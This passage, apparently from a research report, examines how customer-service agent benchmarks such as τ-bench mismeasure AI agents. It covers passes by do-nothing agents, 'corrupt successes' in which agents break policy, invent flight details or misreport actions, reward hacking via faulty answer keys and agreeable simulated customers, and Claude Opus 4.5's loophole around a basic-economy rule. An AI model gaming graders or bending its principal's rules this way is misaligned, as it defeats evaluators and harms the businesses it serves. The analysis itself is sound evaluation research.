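Similar tasks also provide less information than the same number of varied ones. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 40 tasks from a coding benchmark. The scores had a standard deviation of 7.1 points when the tasks came from the whole benchmark and 9.0 points when they came from only two software projects. Forty tasks from two projects measured the score about as precisely as 26 random ones. τ²-bench's telecom tasks, which all combine the same small faults, may have a similar problem, although Qiu didn't test them.

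Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard formula for error bars usually makes them far too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. For an agent that fails one of 114 telecom tasks, the formula gives a 95% interval from 97.4% to 100.8%, which includes impossible scores. A Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%, runs from 95.2% to 99.8%.

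### What to publish with a score

Besides the score, it would be most useful to report the number of successes and runs for each task. Readers could then calculate pass^k and pass@k themselves, for any k up to the number of runs, and notice when a paper has mixed the two formulas. They could also compare two agents task by task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares results this way because pass^k is an average and can hide improvement on some tasks and decline on others.

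Developers also need to set the number of runs in advance and report all of them, including runs that crashed. Thinkingbox counts crashes as failures, but a developer who quietly reruns them instead will get a higher score. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement on the 500 coding tasks takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. With 50 tasks of similar difficulty, it would take about ten times as many runs.

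Readers also need to know which model played the customer, at what temperature, and how often that model made a task impossible. Thinkingbox set the customer model's temperature to 0.3, between the values used in τ-bench and τ²-bench.

Repeating a test often costs little. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer, one run of all 279 τ²-bench tasks cost about $40 in 2025, so twenty runs would have cost about $800.

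## How an agent can pass without serving the customer

End-state grading compares the final database with the expected one, so it can pass an agent that never answered the customer or that broke the company's rules while reaching the right result. Repeated trials expose agents that passed by luck, but not agents that pass for the wrong reason every time.

### Agents that do nothing

Suppose a customer asks an airline to cancel a flight and refund a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, checks the policy and explains why it has to refuse. This changes nothing in the database, so the answer key lists no changes. If the task also doesn't require the agent to say anything specific, any agent that leaves the database unchanged passes, even one that ends the conversation without saying a word.

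Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, measured how often this happens. Their paper introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, for people who build or use agent benchmarks, and applies it to ten benchmarks, including τ-bench. They tested two trivial agents on τ-bench, one that ends every conversation immediately and one that outputs all the data. The table's last row gives the results for GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests by Yao and colleagues.

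| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 35.2% | 61.2% |

On airline tasks, a program with no language model beat GPT-4o. The program's score stays at 38% no matter how many attempts the test requires.

The data-dumping agent passes one more airline task and about four more retail tasks. For these, the answer key requires no database change, only a short piece of text such as "4", and any long printout of the database will contain a 4. The trick fails on tasks like Mei Davis's, where the agent must also return the water bottle and calculate a saving, which is one of the two required amounts.

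τ-bench's transfer tool doesn't change the database, so an agent that immediately transferred every customer to a human should pass the same tasks as the do-nothing agent. It would also look much less suspicious. No company would deploy an agent that stays silent, but it might deploy one that transfers too many callers.

According to Zhu and colleagues, the fault inflates measured performance by 38%. That figure is an upper limit, because a capable agent earns many of these passes by refusing properly, and only the unearned ones inflate its score. An agent that tries to help can also fail these tasks. If GPT-4o had left the database alone in all 19 of these airline tasks, it would have scored at least 38%. It scored less, so it must sometimes have granted a request that it should have refused.

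In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) later found a slightly lower rate for retail. An empty run passed 5 of the 115 tasks, or 4.3%, while the checklist's 6.0% corresponds to about seven. Neither paper explains the difference. The public tasks may have changed between the two tests, since the benchmark's developers have corrected some of them.

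Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the grader detects ordinary mistakes. When they altered one database change in a recorded conversation that had passed, its score fell from 1 to 0. A conversation with a wrong answer in place of the required text also scored 0. The grader works as designed when the answer key contains something to compare, and the problem is limited to tasks where the key is empty or nearly empty.

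### Is the task or the grader at fault?

The checklist separates two kinds of validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that a passing grade shows that the agent solved the task. For example, a coding benchmark lacks task validity if the agent can open the file with the answers, and it lacks outcome validity if faulty code can pass its tests.

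Zhu and colleagues classify the do-nothing problem inconsistently. In their introduction, they give it as an example of poor task validity, because the agent passes without knowing any ticketing rules. But in their detailed assessment, they give τ-bench full marks on all ten task-validity checks and record the empty answer keys under outcome validity. For WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, they count a do-nothing agent's passes against task validity instead.

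The classification depends on what counts as solving the task. If the agent only has to leave the database unchanged, the silent agent has solved the task without the relevant ability, and the author needs a better task. If the agent also has to answer the customer, the silent agent has not solved the task and the grade is wrong. The second reading makes more sense for customer service, because a caller who hears nothing has not been helped. It also makes the problem easier to fix, since the author can keep the task and add a check.

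The assessment lists two further weaknesses in outcome validity, both in the text check. An agent can satisfy the check by listing every possible answer, as the data-dumping agent does. The check also ignores negation, so an agent that told Davis "you would not save 54.04" would still have supplied the required string.

### What the policy-removal test showed

The 2024 test without the policy, described earlier, helps explain why an agent that does nothing scores so well on airline tasks. Yao and colleagues ran the test on GPT-3.5 as well as GPT-4o. The figures are success rates in per cent.

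| Agent and domain | With policy | Without policy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retail | 61.2 | 56.8 | −4.4 |
| GPT-3.5, retail | 20.0 | 14.5 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o, airline | 33.2 | 10.8 | −22.4 |
| GPT-3.5, airline | 10.8 | 9.6 | −1.2 |

Unlike GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 scored only slightly lower without the rules in either domain. Yao and colleagues conclude that it couldn't cope with the airline's rules even when it had them.

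Without the policy, GPT-4o scored 10.8% on the airline tasks, far below the 38% for doing nothing. It passed an average of 5.4 of the 50 tasks. Even if all of these were among the 19 that the do-nothing agent passes, GPT-4o failed at least 13 of the 19. Those tasks require no text, so it almost certainly failed them by changing the database. This assumes that the tasks were much the same in 2024 and 2025, but the gap between the scores is large. Without the rules, GPT-4o seems to have given customers most of what they asked for.

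The airline domain therefore largely measures whether an agent knows when to refuse. Retail mostly measures whether it can find the right order and item and make the right change. Unfortunately, a silent agent earns its highest score in the airline domain, which depends more on the policy than retail does.

More recent runs show a similar contrast. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on τ²-bench and counted the conversations in which an agent changed the database although the task called for no change. This happened in 58 of 300 airline conversations (19.3%) and 2 of 240 retail conversations (0.8%). The airline conversations include many tasks in which a change was correct. If about 38% of the airline tasks still called for no change, the agents changed the database in roughly half of the conversations on those tasks.

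The removal test would be harder to interpret if someone repeated it now, because a model that lost few points without the policy might be relying on common sense or might have memorised the published rules.

### The right database by the wrong steps

An agent can also reach the expected database while misleading the customer or skipping a required step. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this "corrupt success". Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, keeps τ-bench's own result and adds six conditions, each scored 0 or 1:

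- **Policy compliance:** the agent's actions follow the policy.
- **Policy faithfulness:** what it tells the customer about the policy is true.
- **Execution consistency:** it did what it claims to have done.
- **Data faithfulness:** the prices, dates and other facts it reports match the records.
- **Intent adherence:** it respects the wishes the customer has stated.
- **Question fulfilment:** it answers every direct question or explains why it can't.

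The new score is the product of all seven values, so one violation anywhere in the conversation turns a success into a failure. Cao and colleagues tested three agents four times on each task, with GPT-4.1 simulating the customer. GPT-5 read the policy, the task's expected result and the whole conversation, then judged the six conditions.

| Agent and domain | Reported success | Success without violations | Successes with a violation | All four attempts, reported | All four, without violations |
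|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained at least one violation. On retail tasks, Mistral was ahead of Kimi by the usual score but well behind it once violations counted. If the do-nothing agent's 38% still holds for the version of the airline tasks that Cao and colleagues used, that agent is more consistent over four attempts than either Kimi or Mistral, even by the usual score.

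Some of these violations would matter a great deal to a customer. Mistral miscalculated refunds and invented flight details, and the database can't record that the customer now expects the wrong amount. Other violations are minor. The agent that booked Mia Li's flight to Seattle gave a wrong reason for the limit of one travel certificate, and under these rules that remark alone would probably make a good booking count as a corrupt success. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their score weights all violations equally, so the 27% to 78% is the share of successes with at least one violation. The share in which the customer was harmed must be smaller.

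They checked the judge by reading all 131 airline successes it had flagged, and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the agent. This check finds false alarms but not violations the judge missed, so the true shares could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations as well as its competitors', and it came out best. That result may well be deserved, but a second judge from another company would have made the comparison more convincing.

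Some corrupt successes were accidents. They happened when a simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could act. If the policy forbade that action, the agent passed despite being about to take it, because the database stayed unchanged.

Im reports that Rabinovich and colleagues (2026) counted individual actions instead of whole conversations. They found that 8% to 17% of the tool calls that changed records in τ²-bench's airline domain were hidden policy violations, even though the final database was correct. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from Cao and colleagues, because they cover only changes to records, not what the agent said.

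### Can an AI judge do better?

Comparing databases misses a lot, so another option is to have a language model read the conversation and decide whether the agent did well. Companies often do this with live conversations, which have no answer key. Im's study tested how far these judgments can be trusted, using 2,160 conversations: 90 airline and retail tasks, two agents, four set-ups with different safeguards, and three runs of each combination. The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, saw the messages and tool calls but not the policy or the answer key.

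When the judge read the same conversation twice, it reached the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with end-state grading on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that end-state grading failed, and failed only 17 that end-state grading passed. A judge that passed every conversation would have agreed with end-state grading 53.4% of the time, less than three points lower.

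These figures don't show which verdicts were right, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations by hand without seeing any grader's verdict. In 11 of the 120, the agent had changed the database when it should have changed nothing. The judge passed all 11, or 10 of them when it received full transcripts instead of shortened ones. In Im's main example, an agent cancels a reservation that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel. The customer is satisfied and the conversation ends politely, so it looks like good service to a reader who doesn't know the rule.

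Im also tried a simple rule that uses no language model. The rule fails an agent that changes the database when the task calls for no change, or makes no change when the task calls for one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it could not have missed any, because Im counted a conversation among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the answer key didn't expect, which is what the rule detects. Ordinary end-state grading also failed the agent in all 11 conversations.

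The two annotators found 53 conversations in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing records, including cases where it should have made a change but didn't. End-state grading marked 40 of these as failures, the simple rule 24, and the GPT-4.1-mini judge between 6 and 9, depending on what it was given to read. In most of the conversations the rule missed, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

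The rule also requires knowing in advance whether each task calls for a change. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. That seems difficult for the cases that matter most, since whether an airline should cancel a booking depends on the ticket and when the customer bought it. The rule would also pass the do-nothing agent on every task that calls for a refusal.

Stronger judges made different mistakes. The table shows how each grader handled the 11 forbidden changes and the 55 conversations that the annotators considered entirely correct. All the judges in the table read full transcripts.

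| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| End-state grading | 0 | 9 |

Giving the policy to the two older models changed almost nothing. Giving it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer reasoning model, made it catch every forbidden change but also fail most of the good conversations.

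Some of those 40 failures may depend on how compliance is defined. The two annotators at first agreed in only 65% of conversations on whether the agent had followed the policy. They then decided to judge compliance by the final state and ignore missteps that the agent had corrected, which raised their agreement to 74%. A judge that flags a corrected misstep counts as wrong by this standard, though Cao and colleagues would count the same misstep as a violation. Im's results don't show how many of the 40 failures arose this way.

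Other studies report better results for AI judges. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), judges that checked conversations against detailed constraints for each scenario agreed with people more than 90% of the time. Cao and colleagues' judge also had the expected result of each task, whereas Im's judges did not. This suggests that a judge does much better when it is given a description of a correct outcome. A benchmark can supply that information, but a company reviewing live calls usually can't. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and definitions, so confirming this would take an experiment that varied only the judge's information.

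### Fixes that work

The most direct way to stop silent passes is to require the agent to tell the customer something. Matching an exact string works well enough for an amount of money but poorly for a refusal, which an agent can word in many ways. τ²-bench already lets task writers add a plain-English statement for a language model to check. Checking the statement "The agent told the customer that the ticket is non-refundable" would fail both the silent agent and the one that transfers everybody. This is also a much narrower judgment than whether the conversation went well, which Im's judges got wrong.

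Benchmark authors can check refusals without a language model by requiring the agent to record them. In Microsoft's Thinkingbox example, the agent must close the support ticket with the correct resolution, so an agent that does nothing fails. An agent that does nothing also fails τ²-bench's telecom tasks, because the customer's phone is broken at the start and must work at the end.

To catch forbidden steps, a benchmark has to check the steps themselves. A program can do this for only some rules, by reading the log of tool calls to confirm, for example, that the agent looked up the customer before changing an order. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act as advocates for patients, has 210 rules about what an agent must not do. Its software enforces 76 of them, and breaking one counts against the agent. The other 134 require someone to interpret the conversation, so the benchmark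 leaves them out of the score. It also reports how often agents reached the right final state whether or not they broke these rules, so readers can see how many got there improperly.

A check on steps can be faulty. Im tested safeguards in which a language model reviewed each database change before the agent made it, but the safeguards did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one retail conversation, the reviewing model rejected a legitimate change five times because it couldn't confirm the order's status. The status was at character 950 of the order record, but the program gave the reviewing model only the first 800 characters of each message. The safeguard then blocked the change and ended the conversation. A grader that reviews steps afterwards could make the same mistake if it worked from shortened records.

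The easiest fix is to publish the scores of trivial agents, since a do-nothing agent needs no language model. Few benchmarks do this. Of the ten that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, reported such a baseline. In a sample report for BIRD, a benchmark in which models write database queries, they included the 0% score of an agent that does nothing. For τ-bench, a reader who sees an airline score of 45% should also see the do-nothing agent's 38%. The score of an agent that transfers every customer would also be useful, because companies might actually deploy something similar.

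Reporting two scores, one for tasks that call for a change and one for tasks that don't, would be better than subtracting the baseline from an agent's score. Subtraction would unfairly remove passes that a good agent had earned. With two scores, the do-nothing agent would get 0% on the first group and close to 100% on the second. An agent that grants every request would do badly on the second group, however good its average.

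## How a correct agent can be marked wrong

End-state grading can also fail an agent that did everything right. One τ-bench airline task involves a customer with a delayed flight who doesn't want to change or cancel the reservation. The policy allows compensation for a delay only if the customer does one or the other, so the agent should offer none. The original answer key, however, includes a $150 travel certificate, so an agent must break the policy to pass.

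Cuadron, Yu and colleagues found this error when they reviewed every airline and retail task for Amazon (*SABER*, 2025). They estimate that faulty tasks limit agents to about 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail. An honest agent would struggle to score far above these limits, so a near-perfect score on the uncorrected tasks could mean that an agent has learned the answer key, including its mistakes.

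### Faults in the airline tasks

Princeton's results page for all 50 tasks, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, counts 24 of them as faulty. Princeton bases its main results on the other 26. An audit reported in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found 25 faulty tasks of three kinds.

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key contradicts the policy | 9 | The key cancels a reservation although the customer has no reason that the policy accepts |
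| The customer's instruction is ambiguous | 8 | The instruction mentions a "wasted" certificate without defining it |
| The database or grader contains an error | 8 | The key has a different birth date from the one the agent's tool returns |

An honest agent has almost no chance of passing some of these tasks. Cuadron and colleagues describe an answer key that requires booking a seat for Evelyn Wilson, although the customer asked for one for Liam Wilson. They found similar errors in retail. In a task involving the order that contains Mei Davis's water bottle, the key requires exchanging an item for itself, which the policy forbids.

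Ambiguous instructions lower a correct agent's score more over repeated attempts than on a single one. Cuadron and colleagues counted 31 airline and 53 retail instructions in τ-bench that lacked necessary detail, although each was meant to allow only one outcome. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when they have two on file and the answer key accepts only one. If the simulated customer picks a card at random each time, a faultless agent has a 50% chance of passing once but only a 0.4% chance of passing eight times in a row.

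Princeton's results for the same 13 agents on both sets of tasks give an idea of the overall effect.

| | All 50 tasks | 26 tasks without known faults |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Highest score | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| Lowest score | 21.3% | 32.1% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 37.5 to 51 points, because good and bad agents alike fail tasks with wrong answer keys. The two averages also imply that the agents passed about 25% of the faulty tasks, so faulty tasks are not always impossible, and some of the passes may have been deserved.

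### Checking tasks against conversation logs

Kirgis and colleagues began with runs of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. The second pattern is a particularly good sign that the answer key is wrong, because a better agent is more likely to follow the policy and therefore to fail a task whose key violates it.

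The researchers then had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read failed conversations together with the policy and the answer key. The models first checked whether the agent had clearly broken a written rule or ignored what the customer wanted. If it had done neither, they looked for a specific fault in the task: a key that contradicts the policy, a key that relies on different data from what the tools returned, or an instruction with several reasonable readings. The models had to cite evidence from the conversation. Finally, the researchers checked each task by hand.

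The table compares this manual check with the two models' verdicts and with Amazon's review.

| Audit | Tasks flagged | Confirmed by the manual check | Faulty tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 24 | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 1 |

The models missed few faulty tasks but raised many false alarms. A maintainer who deleted every task that GPT-5 flagged would have had only 15 left. The few misses are also weaker evidence of the models' accuracy than they appear, because the researchers started from the models' findings.

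The agreement with Amazon is stronger evidence, because Kirgis and colleagues learned of Amazon's review only after finishing their own. The two lists of faulty tasks, one of 24 and one of 25, had 20 tasks in common, while random lists of those sizes would share about 12. Still, two careful teams disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks, so the exact number of faulty tasks depends partly on judgement.

When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the 25 faulty tasks, the agents' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the excluded tasks was therefore only 1.6%. Agents sometimes passed a faulty task but almost never passed one five times in a row.

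Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original tasks hid about half of the agents' ability. This may somewhat overestimate the agents, because the audit, like the original checks on τ-bench's tasks, would have missed tasks that wrongly pass bad agents. Removing only the tasks that wrongly fail good agents raises scores.

In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. A company would probably prefer an agent that fails by making a clumsy booking to one that fails by giving refunds the policy forbids.

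### Signs of a learned answer key

Faulty tasks can help expose agents that have seen the answers. Passing the $150 certificate task is weak evidence of this, because an agent may pass by being too generous. But if an agent books Evelyn Wilson's seat when the customer asked for Liam Wilson's, it has most likely learned the answer key.

The average of 1.6% is mild evidence against memorisation. An agent that had memorised the airline keys should have passed the faulty tasks every time, but the 13 agents rarely did. The evidence is weaker than if the tasks had been chosen at random, because the researchers searched for faults partly among tasks that agents rarely passed. It also doesn't rule out memorisation by later models.

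Old answer keys are still useful after corrections. An agent that gives the old, wrong answer to a corrected task has probably seen the earlier file. Evaluators could keep a list of these answers and report how often an agent gives them.

A developer can also teach an agent the answer key's mistakes without intending to game the benchmark. If the developer trains the agent on the uncorrected tasks and uses the benchmark's grade as the reward, the agent gets more reward for issuing certificates that the policy forbids, so its score rises even though its service gets worse.

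### Amazon's and Anthropic's corrections

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answer keys, added detail to the customers' instructions, and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. Sierra calls Amazon's version τ²-Bench Verified because τ²-bench kept the same airline and retail tasks.

Some corrections let the answer key accept more than one result. In one flight-booking task, the original key accepted only a booking with no bags, and the corrected key accepts either no bags or three free ones. This partly abandons the rule that each task must have a single outcome, but it is fairer than failing an agent over a choice the customer left open.

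Of the 18 corrections listed for retail, ten change what the final records should contain, so they can affect the score. The other eight only allow the same changes in a different order, replace one lookup with another, or remove an unnecessary calculation. Comparing final databases should already ignore those differences. The ten corrections affect about 9% of the 115 tasks, which fits the estimated limit of 92%.

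A few of the airline corrections are debatable. In one task, the customer claims the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. The original answer key expected no cancellation, but the corrected key expects the agent to look up the reservation and cancel it. Unless the reservation qualifies for cancellation anyway, the corrected key rewards an agent for taking the customer's word. The task could reasonably be used to test whether an agent resists such a claim.

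Correcting an answer key can also let the do-nothing agent pass a task, as removing the $150 certificate does. At least two other airline corrections have the same effect. Four others add a database change to a key that had none, so the number of tasks the do-nothing agent passes may not have changed much overall.

Anthropic made its own corrected version of the airline tasks for the Claude Opus 4.5 system card and submitted the fixes to the benchmark's maintainers. A company that studies its own models' failures will find the faults that hurt those models, so outside review of such fixes is important.

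Sierra included corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others in τ³-bench. The documentation in *tau2 bench* lists more than 75 task fixes. The fixes remove incorrect expected actions, clarify instructions, resolve impossible constraints, and tell simulated customers what to do if their first choice isn't available.

### How far the scores moved

The table gives single-attempt airline scores, in per cent, before and after corrections. The first three rows come from Cuadron and colleagues and the last three from Anthropic, which used different corrections.

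| Model | Original | Corrected | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | +33.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | +20.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3 | 58.5 | +9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1 | 87.8 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0 | 77.9 | +14.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 77.4 | +7.4 |

On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 went from last to first among the three models that Amazon tested. Its gain of 34 points is far too large to be due to chance. In Anthropic's results, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level on the original tasks, at almost exactly the limit that Cuadron and colleagues had estimated, but Opus 4.5 was ten points ahead on the corrected tasks.

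Retail scores changed less, by 2.6 points for Qwen3, 4.3 for GPT-5 and 9.0 for Claude Sonnet 4. This is expected, because retail had fewer serious faults for its size.

Faulty tasks can also distort comparisons between methods. Amazon's paper mainly presents SABER, a safeguard that uses a helper model to remind the agent of the rules and have the customer confirm each change to the records. SABER raised GPT-5's airline score by 17.3 points on the original tasks but only 3.1 on the corrected ones. Asking for confirmation may have helped mainly with unclear instructions, which the corrections had clarified.

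The gains differ so much between models that adding a fixed number of points to an old score doesn't convert it into a new one. A model that scores 75% on the corrected tasks may be worse than one that scores 65% on the originals. Two corrected scores aren't necessarily comparable either, because Amazon, Anthropic and Sierra each produced their own corrected version.

Differences in set-up also make scores harder to compare. GPT-5 scores 58.0% on the airline tasks in Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a separate implementation of the benchmark, and 62.5% on the official leaderboard. Both used GPT-4.1 as the customer, but Inspect Evals ran each task once with no limit on messages, while the leaderboard ran each task four times with a limit of 100. The Inspect Evals score has a standard error of 7.1 points, so the two results are compatible. Amazon's 45.3% and 78.9% come from another set-up, with Claude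 Sonnet 4 as the customer and a limit of 30 turns.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers handle this problem with version numbers. If they change the tasks, prompts or tools in a way that could affect results, they raise the first number, and developers must run their agents again. Developers also need to state the version when they report a τ-bench score. The default task set in τ³-bench keeps the original structure, so readers can't tell from the domain name and number of tasks whether a developer used the corrected version.

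### The Claude Opus 4.5 loophole

A wrong birth date in an answer key is clearly a mistake, but it is harder to say who was right when an agent and a task's author read the same policy differently. Anthropic reported such a disagreement in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5.

τ²-bench's airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights. It also lets passengers change their cabin class, and it lets passengers in other cabins change their flights. Opus 4.5 combined the two permissions. It upgraded the customer from basic economy, with the customer paying the difference, and then changed the flight. In some cases it could also downgrade the ticket again afterwards. The grader expected the agent to refuse the request, so these conversations failed.

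The model's written reasoning shows that it found this route deliberately. In one conversation it wrote, "Wait—this could be a solution!", listed the two steps and concluded that they were within the policy. Anthropic believes empathy for the customers drove this behaviour. When a simulated customer needed to reschedule after a death in the family, the model called the situation "heartbreaking" in its reasoning.

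The system card reports a second loophole, in which the model cancelled the reservation and booked a new one, on the grounds that this wasn't a modification. Cancelling and rebooking is also the right answer in the example that introduces τ-bench, where Mia Li may cancel a basic economy ticket within 24 hours of booking it. So whether it is good service or a loophole depends on whether the policy allows the cancellation.

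In its notes on one airline task, Amazon describes the airline's policy as upgrading a basic economy ticket before changing the flight, and the corrected answer key accepts this. Anthropic, however, describes the same two steps as a way to reach an outcome that the policy "was designed to prevent".

In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi defends the model, arguing that a company should expect agents to use whatever its rules permit unless it has also told them to follow the spirit of those rules. thezvi would expect a human representative to do the same, and reports that airline staff have done so in exactly this situation. Anthropic's launch post, which thezvi quotes, calls the behaviour "creative problem solving" that testers and customers value, but adds that finding clever ways around intended limits could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

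The case against the model is that the agent works for the airline as well as the customer. Basic economy is cheap partly because passengers can't change their plans. If an agent tells everyone how to get around this, fewer passengers have a reason to pay for a flexible ticket when they book. A good employee who noticed such a gap might reasonably think the airline hadn't intended it. When thezvi put the question to several models, Opus 4.5's answer leaned towards helping the customer, while the answers from Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 favoured the airline.

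The defence is fairly convincing when the customer keeps the more expensive ticket, because the airline receives the higher fare and the customer gets what that fare normally includes. It is much weaker when the agent downgrades the ticket afterwards, because the customer ends up with a basic economy ticket for a different flight, which is what the rule forbids.

The model didn't game the benchmark in either case, since using the loophole scored lower than a flat refusal would have. The corrected airline tasks address the loopholes, but they also fix other problems, so the 17.7-point rise in the model's score doesn't measure how much the loopholes had lowered it.

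The model stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic also tested a clearer policy, which stated that the aim was to prevent modifications by any route, including indirect ones. This suggests that the model would follow the rule once the airline's intent was clear, and that the original failures partly measured how precisely the policy was worded. Anthropic advises companies to write policies that name the outcome they want to prevent, and recommends against using the original airline tasks to compare models or measure how well they follow policies.

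However, companies will never close every gap in their rules, so it is still useful to know how an agent handles one. A benchmark could include the same request under two policies, one that expressly permits upgrading first and one that forbids every route to a change. An agent that reads carefully should pass both. A third version could leave the question open and pass an agent that checks with a supervisor before changing the ticket.

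## Agents that overfit to the simulated customer

During training, an agent can learn the habits of its simulated customer as well as the mistakes in a faulty answer key. Many developers now train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If one language model plays the customer in every practice conversation, some of what the agent learns may work only on that model. This simulator overfitting can raise a benchmark score even if the agent has never seen the test tasks.

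### How the training works

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a typical set-up. They first trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 2,000 synthetic conversations, a stage they call the cold start. They then trained the models on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4o playing the customer.

The agent holds eight separate conversations about each task. A conversation earns a reward r of 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each conversation with the other attempts at the same task:

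**A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / standard deviation of r**

If two of the eight conversations succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage A of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the successes and less likely to write what it wrote in the failures. If all eight conversations have the same result, the agent learns nothing from them. Twenty-five passes through the 165 tasks add up to 33,000 conversations.

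The advantage applies to the whole conversation. If the agent succeeds after asking a pointless question, the algorithm reinforces the question along with the booking.

*LOGIGEN* tries to assign credit more precisely by giving partial rewards. It counts the database rows that differ from the expected result, D, and measures progress after each turn t:

**P_t = 1 − min(D_t, D_0) / D_0**

Suppose a task requires changes to four records. After three correct changes, P is 0.75, although τ-bench's grader would still give the agent 0. If a turn reduces P or breaks a rule that the database enforces, the algorithm lowers the advantage for that turn, even if the conversation later succeeds. But a message to the customer doesn't change the database, so the correction can't distinguish a useful question from a phrase that merely suits the simulator.

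Zhao and colleagues instead simplified the reward by dropping τ-bench's check on the information given to the customer, because the check made it harder for the model to learn which tools to use. The agent could then earn full reward for returning Mei Davis's water bottle without telling Davis how much the return would save. Like the do-nothing agent, it could also earn full reward by staying silent on any task that requires no database change.

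The agents don't seem to have settled on refusing to help, since they transferred fewer customers to humans as training went on. They also used the calculator less. Zhao and colleagues consider this a gain in efficiency, but the agents also had less reason to calculate amounts they no longer had to report.

### What an agent can exploit

When the reward depends on the final state of the database, an agent can't get credit for a wrong booking by persuading an agreeable simulated customer that it is correct. But the agent can still learn ways to reach the right booking that wouldn't work with a real customer.

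Suppose an agent happens to open a conversation with "Tell me everything I should know before I start". A real person booking a flight would probably mention the destination and the date, but a simulated customer has its whole instruction in its prompt, so it may recite the earliest departure time, the number of bags and the order in which to use two travel certificates. Conversations that start this way succeed more often, so the agent learns to always use this opening. It gets less practice at asking about bags or payment, and with a real customer it may never find out about the second certificate.

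An agreeable customer also leaves the agent's bad habits uncorrected. If the customer confirms every summary, however confusing, the agent has no incentive to write clearer ones. The system that Cheng and colleagues trained, described earlier, had this problem.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* gives a mathematical limit on how far such differences can mislead training. Let J_real be the total reward an agent can expect with real users and J_sim the total it can expect with the simulator. Then

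**|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max × Σ (H − i) δ_i**, summed over turns i = 0 to H − 1

Here H is the number of turns and R_max is the largest possible reward for one turn. δ_i measures how much the simulator's replies at turn i differ from a person's, by adding up the differences in probability over all possible replies. Early differences matter most because they affect every later turn. If δ is the same at every turn, doubling the length of the conversation makes the limit almost four times as large.

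This quadratic growth requires that the agent can earn rewards at every turn. With a single reward at the end, as in τ-bench, the same reasoning gives a limit that grows only in proportion to the number of turns. The limit is also not an estimate of the likely gap, because two customers can phrase everything differently and still lead the agent to the same booking.

### The low-temperature customer

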